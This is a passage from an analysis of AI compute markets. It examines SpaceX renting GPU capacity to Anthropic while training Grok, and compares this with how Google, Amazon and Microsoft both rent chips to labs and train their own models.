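SpaceX differs most from CoreWeave in its contracts. SpaceX's main tenants can leave early, so it bears most of the risk that its chips will lose value. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX borrows on its own credit rather than against its contracts. A young neocloud with the same contracts would probably struggle to borrow at all, but SpaceX has Starlink, a rocket business and the cash from its share sale.

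### Companies that do both

SpaceX plans to train Grok 5 while offering outside customers what the prospectus passage Willison quoted calls "select compute capacity." These plans are compatible, and Google had been doing much the same for years on a larger scale.

Google's agreement with Anthropic reportedly covers up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic has also ordered more TPU capacity from suppliers including Google, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and expects that order to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. At the same time, Google trains Gemini, one of the leading model families and a competitor to Claude.

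Large rentals don't have to deprive Gemini of chips, because Google can build capacity for a customer that signs years in advance. The customer's money helps pay for capacity that Google might not otherwise have built. Larger orders also spread the cost of designing TPUs over more chips, including those Google's researchers use.

Google can afford to expand for both purposes. Its advertising business is very profitable, and by June 2026 the company had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). But even with that money, data centers take time to build, so when demand for Gemini Enterprise exceeded Google's plans, it had to rent GPUs from SpaceX.

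Amazon and Microsoft also rent computing power to frontier labs while training their own models. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110.0 billion through April 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion through May 2033, Zinner reports. Neither Amazon's Nova models nor Microsoft's MAI models have ranked alongside the best from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, even though both companies have enormous computing power.

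Amazon and Microsoft show that a company can have plenty of money and chips without having a leading model, but they aren't good evidence that renting out data centers holds a lab back. Microsoft, for example, relied on OpenAI's models for years and had less reason to build its own. If Grok stayed behind, SpaceX could still have a large and useful cloud business.

Smaller AI companies have had more trouble becoming landlords. Poolside, a startup that makes AI models for programming, planned a 2-gigawatt campus in Texas with CoreWeave as its main tenant. CoreWeave withdrew after Poolside missed a deadline to bring the first GPU cluster online, according to measuredai. Some startups were reportedly taking a less ambitious route in early December by renting out spare servers, which earns back part of their costs without requiring them to build anything.

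### Who gets the chips in a shortage?

A company that is both a cloud provider and a lab has to decide who goes without when there aren't enough chips. In January 2026 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors that Microsoft supplies its own products first, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. She said it then sets aside capacity for research and product development, and Azure, its cloud business, gets the rest.

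Azure's revenue had grown by 39% in a year, and Hood said growth would have been above 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that Microsoft brought online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft was therefore giving up some cloud revenue to protect its own products and research, at a time when customers wanted more than it could supply.

Microsoft can apply this order only to capacity it hasn't already promised, because taking chips back from a customer could mean breaking a contract. The earlier decision about how much capacity to sell is more important. If the company sells too much, its researchers may have to wait for the next data center, even if they are high on the list of priorities.

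Hyperscalers can get around this by renting from other companies. In September 2025, Microsoft signed a five-year deal with the neocloud Nebius for $17.4 billion of capacity, in addition to what it was renting from CoreWeave. Google also turned to SpaceX for capacity. Renting costs more than using chips they own, but it lets them supply their customers without taking machines away from researchers.

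The kind of chip matters as well as the number. A cloud company could keep half its GPUs and still leave its researchers badly equipped if tenants got all the newest ones. It could also rent out most of its older chips with little effect on training.

A company could instead charge its research teams what an outside customer would pay. This makes them less likely to waste chips, but like Musk's emphasis on revenue per GPU, it favors work that earns money quickly.

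### How can outsiders tell a lab from a landlord?

There is no accepted test, but the comparison companies suggest five things to look at.

| Measure | A lab that also rents | A landlord that also trains |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | Models or other products bring in more than rent | Rent brings in most of the money |
| Computing power kept | Researchers have enough of the newest, best-connected chips | Researchers get what tenants don't want |
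| Use of new capital | The company builds for its own models as well as tenants | The company builds mainly to fill tenants' orders |
| Research staff | A stable team can train a new model from the beginning | The team is too small or changes too often |
| Standing of its models | At or near the frontier | Well behind it |

CoreWeave is clearly a landlord. It earns almost all its money from renting out computing power, and most of the $30 billion to $35 billion in capital expenditure it planned for 2026 was for customers. It doesn't have a frontier model or a large team trying to build one. Equinix and Digital Realty are even further from being labs, because they generally don't own the chips in their data centers.

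Google matches the other side of the table on every row but one, which is unclear. Advertising still brings in most of its revenue, its researchers have long experience of training large models, and Gemini is competitive. But the same data center may run Gemini in one hall and Claude in another, and outsiders can't tell how much of the planned $80 billion was for Google's own models.

Amazon and Microsoft are mixed cases. Both have research teams and spend heavily on data centers, and neither gets most of its revenue from renting chips to AI labs, but their models are behind those of their largest tenants. In AI they look like cloud companies with labs attached, a position that has been profitable for them and is quite close to Alderson's description of xAI.

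Revenue is probably the least useful of the five measures. A young lab may earn little from its models for years while it trains very large ones, so a single rental contract could make it look like a landlord. But revenue is the easiest measure to find in company accounts, which may be why people rely on it so much.

How a lab's models compare with its rivals' matters most in the end, but that changes slowly because a model released today depends on staff and chips the company had many months ago. If a lab is turning into a landlord, the change should be visible sooner in its research staff and its supply of new chips. The share of computing power it keeps for itself can also mislead if the total is growing fast.

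### What does a tenant risk by renting from a rival?

Anthropic treats access to computing power as one of its main business risks. It told investors in its prospectus that it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" to build and run its models, Forlini reports. It also warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own needs first, and that they might "gain insight" into its business and use what they learned to compete with it.

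Anthropic made these warnings about its main cloud suppliers, but the same reasoning applies to SpaceX.

#### Control of the machines

According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC in June that SpaceX could use the machines it rents to Anthropic for its own models if the agreements ended. Ninety days is a short time to replace hundreds of thousands of GPUs, since a new data center usually takes a year or more to build.

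A supplier could also favor its own lab in smaller ways. It might repair its own machines first after a power failure, or keep the next generation of chips for itself and offer the tenant older ones. A tenant would find this hard to prove and might put up with it while chips were scarce. There is no public evidence that SpaceX has done any of this.

#### Confidentiality

Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data under the SpaceX agreements, but SpaceX can still learn about Anthropic's activity by running the site. A large training run uses electricity in a different pattern than a model answering customers' questions. A competitor with detailed power data might be able to estimate how heavily people use Claude, or notice when Anthropic starts training a new model.

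Anthropic's orders are useful information for SpaceX as it decides how fast to expand its own AI business. SpaceX must have known how much extra capacity Anthropic wanted for December before Anthropic disclosed it in October.

Theft of a model would be much worse. The GPUs must hold the model's parameters in memory to answer questions, and anyone who copied those parameters would have the model itself. This would be far more useful than distillation, which xAI reportedly tried with Claude. Encryption can protect the parameters in storage and on the network, and some newer Nvidia chips can protect them during use. But the tenant still relies on security in a building that its competitor controls.

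Anthropic can limit the damage by keeping its most valuable unreleased models on other suppliers' machines. It reportedly used Colossus 1 for inference, which would fit such a policy, although the site's mix of chips alone would explain the choice. The models that customers use every day would still have to be at Colossus 1.

#### Leverage

Anthropic depends on SpaceX most in the short term, because its commitments for later years are mostly to other suppliers. Its computing commitments total $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The SpaceX agreements are worth at most $120.5 billion.

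Anthropic has also spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies, according to Forlini. This makes it easier to move work when a supplier raises its prices or has a failure, but it doesn't help much if every other supplier is full.

Google and Amazon have a different kind of leverage because they also finance Anthropic. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request, but it can delay some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Zinner reports that Amazon has offered up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Problems with a data center could therefore delay Anthropic's funding as well as its models.

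Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so they lose money if it does badly, but SpaceX has no reported stake. If Claude lost customers to Grok, SpaceX would gain until Anthropic needed fewer of SpaceX's GPUs.
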